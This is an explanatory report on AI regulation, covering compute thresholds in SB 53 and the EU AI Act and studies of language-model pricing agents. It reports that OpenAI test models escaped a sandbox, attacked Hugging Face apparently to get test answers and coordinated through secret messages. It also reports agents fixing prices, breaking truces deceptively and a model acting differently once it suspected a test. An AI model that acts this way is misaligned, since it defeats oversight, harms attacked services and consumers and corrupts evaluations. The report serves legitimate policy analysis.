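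SB 53 is narrower about harms too. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. This definition excludes a loss of a few dollars each for millions of buyers, however large the total.

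### Thresholds that companies wrote for themselves

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI developers agreed to set thresholds at which they would consider a model's severe risks intolerable unless reduced. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a primer for policymakers by the language model company Cohere, mentions this commitment as an alternative to counting compute. Company frameworks usually name dangerous abilities, such as the "Critical" cyber ability that led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra.

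SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) described the dispute as a possible first test of the law, with potential fines in the millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

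Companies can also rewrite their own frameworks. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain thresholds. A law that holds companies to their own promises may give them a reason to promise less.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two statements Anthropic made in November 2026 about whether its threshold for AI research had been met. The company crosses this threshold when AI's help with research doubles the pace at which AI abilities improve. On 9 November, in its safety report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic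 said it had determined that it had met the threshold.

The two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the second on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. But a law that applied only once a particular model failed a particular test would not yet have taken effect, even though Anthropic considered its own threshold met.

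### The case for counting compute

Defenders of compute thresholds value them partly because they exempt small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that training with 10²⁵ FLOPs costs about $7 million. Cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of operations, so 10²⁶ would cost about $70 million. A university laboratory with $100,000 to spend would fall far below both levels, so it would know without hiring a lawyer or running tests that it had no duties under such a rule.

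Compute is also fairly hard to game. A developer can stay below a threshold by training for less time or making the model smaller, but with the same methods this usually produces a less capable and therefore less risky model. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this argument fails if the developer can find better methods, but they regard such improvements as gradual progress rather than evasion.

A third argument is that developers can't always predict what a larger model will be able to do. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Smaller versions got almost no arithmetic problems right before performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOPs. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the answers are scored, because a model that gets more digits right still scores zero until every digit is correct. The article replies that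 all-or-nothing scores are sometimes what matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes. If dangerous abilities can appear this suddenly, it makes sense to require tests based on a model's compute, before anyone has seen the ability.

Heim and Koessler accept that a compute threshold could also trigger safeguards, so long as the regulator can lift them once tests show they are unnecessary. They would also combine compute with other measures at later stages. For example, the number of users is unknown until a model's release but could then help identify the most widely used models.

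### Sara Hooker's case against

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab Cohere For AI, published a long essay against compute thresholds in 2024. According to Cohere's primer on the essay, she disputes both the inference from compute to ability and the inference from ability to risk.

The first step is weak because many other things affect what a model can do. Developers can remove duplicates and poor material from the training data, fine-tune the model on instructions, let it use tools or search for documents, or change its design. Many of these changes require little or no extra training compute. In one of the primer's examples, Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (also called weights), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion.

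This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because the number of parameters is not the amount of compute. A common approximation is:

training FLOPs = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOPs, the same as training a model with 120 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have had as much training compute, or more. Comparing models by FLOPs would give better evidence for Hooker's point.

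The second step, inferring risk from ability, fails whenever the harm depends on how people use a model. A modest chatbot that gives medical advice to millions could easily do more harm than a stronger model that only a few researchers can use. Cohere also worries that thresholds draw the attention of safety staff and regulators to hypothetical future models. In July 2024 it thought that probably no existing model had reached the legal thresholds of the time.

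Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the thresholds, since a first filter can be useful even if it catches some harmless models. But this reply doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which never get further review.

How often that happens depends largely on how fast training methods improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms do as much every nine months as a doubling of compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in about 30 months:

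10²⁶ / 2^(30/9) ≈ 10²⁵

An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOPs when Biden signed the order in October 2023 would take about 10²⁵ by April 2026. To keep covering the same abilities, a regulator would have had to lower the threshold tenfold over that period.

Other changes might lead regulators to raise a threshold, especially if the models it covers turn out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler note that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a threshold set so that only the largest model reaches it will be ten times too low for that purpose 20 months later. Both sides agree that a fixed number goes out of date, and Cohere recommends thresholds that change over time. Agreeing on whether to raise or lower a threshold is harder, because that depends on whether it is meant to cover models above a fixed level of danger or only the few most advanced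 models.

### Gaining ability without more training

Two methods in particular let a model gain ability without adding much to its official count.

One is to spend more compute when the model runs, which engineers call inference. Suppose a model can break into a certain computer system in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

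A model can attempt a task many times with no more training compute than a single attempt requires. Repeated attempts work best when success is easy to recognize, as it is with a break-in. A model can also work longer on one attempt by writing out more intermediate steps. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a popular model may eventually use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than it used in training. That total covers all users, so it reflects the model's popularity more than its ability. A training compute threshold doesn't count any of this inference compute.

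The other method is distillation, training a small model on the output of a larger one. Suppose a large model uses 10²⁴ FLOPs to write a trillion tokens of text. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on that text takes another 3 × 10²³. The EU counts the generation of synthetic data, but the total is still only 1.3 × 10²⁴, about an eighth of its threshold. The recital doesn't list the training of the larger model, which might have taken 10²⁶ FLOPs or more.

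The small model won't learn everything the large one can do, but a developer who mainly wants one dangerous skill may not need the rest. The second developer to reach that skill can often do so with much less compute than the first.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. Staff turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox with no direct internet access, though one internal service could fetch software packages from outside. KQED, drawing on OpenAI's account, reports that the models found and exploited an unknown flaw in this service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because it might hold the answers to the test.

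Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Copies of the models worked as agents, carrying out tasks on their own, and left one another secret messages. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

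SB 53 was supposed to tell the state about dangerous events at AI companies, but a state emergency official testified in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why that is arguably correct. Of the four kinds of incident that developers must report, three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth has three conditions:

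- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring.
- It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behavior.
- The episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

KQED attributes the gap partly to the second condition and says the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. That reading is probably too broad, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, and Arnold and Llerena know of no sign that it planned for an attack on a real company. They consider the third condition the hardest to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited. They also doubt that the agents' behavior clearly counted as deception.

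New York and Illinois define these incidents in the same words, so their laws have the same gap. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must already know a lot about an event to tell whether the law requires a report, although the purpose of reports is to uncover that information. They would require companies to report surprising or dangerous behavior even if it did no harm. They would also give governments more information about models that companies use internally before release.

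Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Its audits might also have helped, since they didn't depend on an incident occurring. But SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as SB 53, and Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, has an obvious interest in the comparison.

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to toughen a law the company had once opposed, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), citing AI agents that had defeated companies' security protocols. The order led to new recommendations two months later.

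Those recommendations go well beyond SB 53. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards instead of leaving them to companies, and independent organizations would test models during training as well as after release. Companies would have to report more kinds of incident. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, the "kill switch" in the headline of CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The state could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

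The announcement describes the baseline standards as applying to all AI companies, but doesn't give a new compute threshold or specify whether the old one would remain. If "all" is literal, small developers would lose the exemption that defenders of compute thresholds consider one of the thresholds' main advantages.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOPs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute, some of them much less. They included models that had advanced the frontier. McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and argued that regulators should also look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes his statement.

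According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes post-training as well as the main run, so a company couldn't push these models over the threshold just by counting compute more thoroughly. The claim is about "most" models, so there may be exceptions. One commenter on the post guessed that Anthropic's largest models, such as Mythos, used more than 10²⁶ operations.

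Anthropic's claim is hard to check because AI companies usually keep their training compute secret. The company also has a reason to look efficient while it prepares to sell shares. But McCandlish used the figures to argue for a rule that would cover more Claude models and, by Anthropic's own estimate, affect the company more than most competitors. The disclosure also gave rivals information Anthropic had previously considered worth hiding.

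If the figures are right, they are stronger evidence than Hooker had in 2024. Hooker's examples were small models that beat older, larger ones, but none was near the top of the field by 2026, while Anthropic's are some of the most capable models in the world. Under SB 53, a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOPs is a frontier developer, but a Claude model below that threshold is not a frontier model. Anthropic would not have to publish a transparency report when releasing it, however capable it was.

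The EU's lower threshold would presumably still catch many of these models. A model that used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs is below California's threshold but at five times the EU's. The disclosure is therefore stronger evidence that 10²⁶ is too high than that regulators should stop counting compute.

McCandlish also blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold for leaving the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation, according to IT之家. The threshold could be part of the reason only if OpenAI's models also fell below it, and no public figure shows whether they did. The state's emergency office instead told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That statement and Arnold and Llerena's reading of the statute suggest that a lower compute threshold alone would not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

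Anthropic had supported SB 53 and called the bill's threshold a starting point. Since June 2026, it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs for models from large AI developers. The restriction to large developers matters more at this level, because many companies could afford a $7 million training run but not a $70 million one. The proposal would exclude those companies by size rather than by compute.

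A lower threshold might not stay useful for long. If algorithmic efficiency keeps doubling every nine months, a tenfold cut offsets about 30 months of progress, which is less than the time between Biden's order and Anthropic's proposal. McCandlish expects progress to accelerate as AI does more of the research on algorithms. backslashN points out that the same trend weakens plans for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a cluster too small to monitor today may soon be large enough to train a dangerous model.

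## Markets of language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

A shop could use an agent that runs on a general-purpose language model, rather than a simple learner, to set its prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI. Fish and colleagues tested language models in the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning.

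### Two prompts in one market

In the main experiment, two firms each had an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4. In every period, the agent received its goal, its costs, both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and chose a price. The agent never received the demand formula or any information that its rival was also a program. The two agents could affect each other only through their prices.

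Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the agent's instructions. Both made long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore different strategies. The first added that it should avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The second allowed risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Neither suggested cooperating with the rival or punishing it.

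Each version ran 21 times for 300 periods, with the same instructions for both firms. Both versions led to prices above the competitive benchmark of 1.47. With the second version, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the profit gain was about 55%. With the first, prices were clearly higher, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.93, and profits were close to the monopoly level.

When asked, agents with the first version consistently answered that a lower price than the rival's sells more, so the second version did not work by supplying a missing fact. A change of emphasis was apparently enough. When the researchers added to the second version that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price stayed at 1.69.

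A shop owner who wants to obey the law would have trouble foreseeing any of this. Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, and it said it wouldn't.

### Pricing without practice

The GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 periods, while Q-learners needed hundreds of thousands. At one price change every five minutes, 300 periods take 25 hours. This largely removes the objection that learning programs are too slow to matter.

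A language model needs no training in the particular market because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text, which probably includes a good deal about prices and competition. It can read a short table of past prices and choose a plausible next one. The developer paid for the long training before the shop signed up.

The GPT-4 agents also kept prices high against unfamiliar rivals, though they had never practised with another program. Q-learners tended to lose their high prices when they met a program they had not trained with. Two shops can also end up with similar software without a secret agreement if both subscribe to the same popular model. But this was a simulation, with only two sellers and customers whose behaviour never changed. Fish and colleagues got similar results with random demand, with products of unequal quality, and in first-price auctions.

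### Price wars in the agents' plans

An agent's notes are in plain English, unlike a Q-learner's table. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. Of these, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of those came from agents with the first version of the instructions, which had produced the higher prices.

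A model's written reasons may have little to do with its choices, so the researchers tested whether changing an agent's notes changed its prices. They rewound runs to an early period, replaced the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Over 3,024 tests, prices rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by 0.038. Both tests erased the agent's other notes, so the opposite results suggest that the agents responded to what the new sentences meant.

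The effect is small in a market where the monopoly markup is about 0.93, and price wars came up in fewer than three sentences in a thousand. The evidence of actual retaliation is also weaker than for Q-learning. When a rival's price was 0.20 lower, an agent with the first version charged only about 0.02 less in the next period, and an agent with the second version hardly reacted. In Calvano and colleagues' test, a forced cut of 0.20 led the rival to cut by about 0.24. The comparison is rough because Fish and colleagues measured ordinary price movements, not forced cuts.

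### Markets with different models

Because real competitors may buy from different AI companies, Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and ran them on the cheapest models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as possible. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table shows averages from the last 50 of 200 periods, over 20 runs of each market. Buyers' benefit is 1 at the competitive price and 0 at the monopoly price.

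| Sellers | Price | Profit gain | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 0.94 |

In 14 of the 20 runs with the four GPT sellers, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying. This hurt the sellers as well as the buyers, so an investigator who looked only at profits would clear the sellers.

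Gemini raised prices the most. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with Gemini sellers started at higher prices and tended to settle at higher prices.

Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. That six-cent difference gave DeepSeek a profit gain of 87%, against 59% for Gemini.

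The gap lasted because the leader rarely cut its price in response. After period 30, a Gemini seller that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller 18%. By the strict definition, these prices were hardly collusive. A rival could have earned much more by cutting its price further. A seller that drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05 raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. The models mostly did not make such cuts, so buyers paid higher prices.

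Lee's data also suggest that worry about price wars does not explain why prices differ between models. Price wars came up in 53% of DeepSeek's notes and 4% of Claude's, yet four Claude sellers charged far more than four DeepSeek sellers. Such worry may still keep one model's prices up.

Many of these prices look like conventions, which persist mainly because everyone already follows them. Runs that settled usually did so within about 30 periods, often with all four sellers charging the same price to the cent. The price they settled on was partly luck. With identical models and instructions, half of the all-DeepSeek runs ended near the competitive price and the rest between 1.6 and 2.2. According to Lee, Riedl (2025) likewise found that groups of language models can coordinate without communicating, to a degree that depends on their prompts.

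Mixing models made no reliable difference overall. None of the seven mixtures had a significant effect on Lee's main test after correction for multiple comparisons, although the market with one seller of each kind was the best for buyers and gave similar results in two separate batches of runs. According to Lee, *Institutional AI* (2026), in which firms chose quantities instead of prices, also found that mixed pairs colluded about as much as matched ones.

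Other differences between sellers seem to matter more. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, ran sellers on open models from DeepSeek and varied one feature at a time:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two that aim for long-run profit | 22% |
| One long-run, one short-run | 10% |
| One with less access to its rival's past prices | 7% |
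| One language model, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| One language model, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Three long-run | 36% |
| Four long-run | 11% |
| Five long-run | 3% |

Two sellers that aimed for short-run profit charged roughly the competitive price. This differs from Fish and colleagues' result, perhaps because Keppo and colleagues gave each seller a time horizon instead of a general preference for earlier profit.

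How well four or five sellers protect buyers depends on the model. The two studies agree quite well for DeepSeek, since Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price, but Lee's four Claude sellers charged about 43% more.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three types, all of which have occurred in simulated markets. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals fail to reach a result that would suit them all. In conflict, agents whose goals differ fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate at someone else's expense.

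Four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini runs are examples of miscoordination. Prices settled at 3.00, where the sellers had opened, and the sellers' notes described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. At that price, 93% of customers bought nothing and each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. By the demand formula, any one seller could have earned about 13 times as much by cutting its price to 2.05, and all four would have gained by cutting to that price together.

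The clearest conflicts come from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its Arena simulation, each model runs a vending machine beside its competitors' machines and can email those competitors. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game from July in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost $1.50, then immediately charged $2.14 itself. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the lower price, Sol complained to the management and demanded a penalty. Over the whole test, however, Opus broke 11 truces, compared with two for GPT and one for the Chinese model Kimi, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

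In the same simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a cartel in February 2026 that raised the price of bottled water to $3, according to Futurism. Unlike the sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment, it could make an explicit deal by email. If human managers did the same, competition authorities would have a much easier case than with learning programs that don't communicate.

The three labels describe how the agents fare with one another, and the public may fare the opposite way. For example, every time agents running vending machines break an agreement on prices, they fail to cooperate, but most of these failures save customers money.

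### Agents that shop

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which language models shopped for customers and responded on behalf of businesses. In the larger version, 100 customers ordered from 300 restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and features, such as outdoor seating, at the lowest price. An order that lacked any of those items or features was worth nothing to the customer.

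When the search tool returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better offer.

Suppose an order is worth $20 to a customer, and one restaurant offers it for $12 within a second while another offers it for $8 a little later. An agent that accepts the first offer leaves the customer $8 better off instead of $12. If most customers use such agents, restaurants have more reason to invest in fast replies than in low prices. Prices could then stay high even if no restaurants coordinate. The experiment did not follow how businesses adapt, so it doesn't show whether this would happen.

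### Whether more capable models do more harm

Lee's study can't settle whether stronger models collude more, because it used only each company's cheapest model. Other experiments point in different directions.

Fish and colleagues repeated their test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, which came out two years after their original experiment. With the first version of the instructions, prices averaged 1.79 and the profit gain was about 43%, whereas GPT-4 had come close to monopoly profits. Buyers probably did somewhat better with the stronger model, though they still paid over 20% more than the competitive price. The agents' memory worked differently in the new test, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

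In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, pairing models of different sizes barely changed prices. When a model with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, prices ended up 21% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for the matched pair. The larger model set the high price and the smaller one followed, but they took much longer to settle than the matched pair.

In one comparison from Andon Labs' simulations, the stronger model was worse for customers. *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, against 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 sent roughly six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to make deals, but the share of its emails that tried to coordinate was also more than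 double that of Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 colluded less than earlier models and earned less, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Later results do not fit a link between good business sense and price-fixing. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion among those three models in four Arena games. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428 when it ran a machine alone, more than the $11,182 that Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists for Opus 5, which had joined price-fixing schemes in July. All three newer models did deceive their suppliers, and four games are too few to show that they would never form a cartel.

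Strong models may also recognize that they are being tested. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon Labs' finding that Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the vending simulation and suspected that the suppliers and complaints were part of an exam. It placed only small orders and ranked 12th. It could behave better or worse with a real shop's money.

More capable shopping agents sometimes served customers worse. When Bansal and colleagues showed the agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with the newer GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. But GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which may have removed much of its advantage. The small open model Qwen3-14b did poorly even with perfect search, because it sometimes bought without comparing offers and sometimes stopped before paying.

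A fairer test would measure pricing skill and collusion separately for many models. *EconEvals* (2025) does this by scoring how well a model finds the best price without competitors and how much it colludes when it has one. The collusion test was small because such experiments are expensive, and its results are preliminary. Without a larger test, there is no good evidence that collusion rises or falls steadily with capability.

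Buyers' losses depend partly on which models a shop's competitors use, whether the shop's own agent runs on a frontier model that a threshold rule covers or on a much smaller one that it doesn't. Lee's DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79 on average alongside two Gemini sellers, 1.53 alongside two Claude sellers, and 1.42 in the market with one seller of each kind. The DeepSeek model, its instructions and its training compute were the same in all three markets.

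## What a rule about single models cannot register

A threshold rule depends only on a model's own compute or capabilities, so it would treat Lee's DeepSeek sellers the same way in every market, however much they charged.

Rules about single models can miss harm from interacting programs because of three gaps, and closing one does not close the others. In the size gap, a program is too small or too limited to reach any threshold. In the unit gap, the harm appears only when several programs interact, so testing one program alone does not reveal it. In the definition gap, the harm falls outside the law's definition of the risks that count.

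### The size gap

A step-by-step count for the Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' market supports the earlier rough estimate that a simple learner needs no more than about 10⁸ operations. In each period, a program finds the best of 15 table entries to choose a price, finds the best of 15 again to value its new situation, and corrects one entry with about half a dozen multiplications and additions. That comes to about 35 operations, or 50 with an allowance for random numbers and bookkeeping. Two programs that learn for a million periods therefore use:

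2 × 1,000,000 × 50 = 10⁸ operations

The EU's threshold is 10¹⁷ times higher, so reaching it would take more than ten million such pairs for every person on Earth. At the speed Heim and Koessler give for an A100 processor, one pair's whole calculation would take less than a millionth of a second.

The estimate could be wrong by a large factor without changing the conclusion. By the same arithmetic, the 1,024 pairs in Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's audit together took about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Frick's neural networks could learn high prices in about 50,000 periods, but updating a network takes more computation than correcting one table entry. If each network had 10,000 weights and learned from 64 past periods at a time, two firms would need about 4 × 10¹¹ operations. The EU's threshold is still 25 trillion times higher.

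Training these programs longer, which takes more compute, doesn't clearly make them more harmful, either. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did one run with five times as much training, and its prices ended slightly below the average of the 1,024 pairs, though a single run is weak evidence.

Lowering the compute threshold would not help. Fitting an ordinary statistical regression to 10,000 records with 100 variables takes about 10,000 × 100² = 10⁸ operations, so a threshold low enough to cover the pricing programs would also cover a student's coursework. Programs that follow fixed rules, such as the Amazon bookseller's rule of multiplying its rival's price by 1.270589, need no training, so no threshold on training compute would cover them.

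*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) describes a similar problem with much larger programs. It estimates the computing power needed for fraud and disinformation campaigns that use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. By its estimates, ordinary jobs such as detecting spam, transcribing customer calls and training a recommender each need more computing power than any of the campaigns. A compute limit strict enough to stop the campaigns would therefore disrupt much legitimate work. The paper covers deliberate misuse, not interacting learners, but the objection to compute limits is even stronger for programs that need only 10⁸ operations.

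Capability thresholds exclude simple learners because they would score zero on the usual tests of dangerous abilities. A table of 3,375 numbers can't find software flaws or help anyone build a weapon. A regulator could add a test for collusion, but would then have to decide which rivals to test the program against.

### The unit gap

Suppose that a person who sets prices for one of the two shops always charges €4, the competitive benchmark. A program competing with that person can do no better than to charge €4 too. Two programs competing with each other learn to charge €6. Compared with a price of €4 at both shops, buyers lose the following amounts each week:

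| | Person sets shop 2's price | Program sets shop 2's price |
|---|---|---|
| Person sets shop 1's price | €0 | €0 |
| Program sets shop 1's price | €0 | €28 |

Of the €28, €24 is the extra people pay for the 12 units they still buy. The other €4 comes from the 4 units they no longer buy, which were worth an average of €1 more to them than the old price.

The table simplifies the pattern at German petrol stations, where margins in two-station markets rose only if both stations adopted pricing software. An inspector who tests either program against a person will find no loss, however precise the measurements, and the results of the two tests will still add up to zero.

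It is also hard to say how much of the loss each program causes. Removing either one eliminates the whole €28, so each seems responsible for all of it, and the two shares add up to €56.

For the same reason, a regulator may have to observe two programs together to detect a harm, but change only one to stop it. Chiodo and Müller point out that the price spiral between the two Amazon booksellers ended when only one of them switched off its pricing program.

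A regulator could instead test each program against a copy of itself, which would reveal the €28 in this example. But the result can depend heavily on the copy's training, because Q-learners tend to stop charging high prices when they face a program they didn't train with. Testing programs that trained together would overstate the harm in a market where rivals change often, while testing programs that trained separately would understate it in a market where the same two programs compete for years. The number of tests also grows quickly with group size. Twenty programs can form 1,540 groups of three if a group can include copies of the same program.

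Some pricing programs don't fit the table. Fast price-matching software can raise prices even when only one firm uses it, and an investigator can examine a shared vendor's product directly.

Sharing a model creates a different problem. The monograph *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) shows that adding more agents doesn't remove the risk they share if they all run on the same model. Suppose each agent's error has two independent parts, one common to all the agents with a standard deviation of €3, and one specific to each agent with a standard deviation of €4. The typical error of one agent is √(3² + 4²) = €5. For the average of 100 agents, it is √(3² + 4²/100), or about €3.03, and adding more agents can't bring it below €3. Testing a single model is more useful here, because every copy has the same flaw. But the test doesn't show how many copies will fail at once, or how they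 will respond to one another.

### Arguments for a wider unit

Several recent works argue that testing one model at a time is not enough, though most are about systems far more capable than a pricing table. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examine "non-model gains", which are improvements in an AI system's abilities that come from sources other than a better underlying model, such as extra computation during use or better tools. They also discuss "diffusion effects", which arise when many AI systems are in use and interact. Their examples include a subtle flaw in a dominant model and a chain of failures among agents in financial markets.

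Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want to add rules for companies, agents and cloud services to the existing rules for models. Their position is compatible with Heim and Koessler's defence of compute thresholds, also written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, because neither paper treats a compute threshold as sufficient.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, argues that governance has to target the whole system of agents because failures "do not decompose across individual agents". The available controls depend on who has authority over that system. One organization may run every agent, several may agree to common rules, or agents may interact without any central authority.

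Applied to pricing programs, this distinction separates two sellers on Amazon, which can set rules for both, from two independent petrol stations on the same road. Reid and colleagues do not apply it this way. They cover only agents built on language models, say their framework may or may not extend to other kinds, and make no policy recommendations.

Chiodo and Müller include simple programs and say that the problem is not limited to AI. In one of their examples, several power companies control their customers' car chargers and appliances, and each company's software waits for the hour when demand is lowest. If all the programs choose 2 a.m., thousands of devices switch on together and may destabilize the grid. If only one company used such software, the same rule would smooth demand.

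Others focus on testing. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which studies these interactions, call it "a false assurance" to assume that agents that are safe alone will be safe together. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, suggests that AI companies test how different models interact and publish the results.

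Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz also describe the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as the first governance framework to acknowledge risks from interactions between agents. The EU's rules for advanced models therefore do not entirely overlook these risks. But the code does not cover the two shops' programs, because they are not general-purpose models.

### The definition gap

Under the EU AI Act, a systemic risk must be "specific to" high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish three ways to read this requirement:

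- Only the most advanced models pose that type of risk. This would exclude many serious risks, because older models can also help with cyberattacks or disinformation.
- The risk is significantly greater with the most advanced models.
- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if weaker models have them too.

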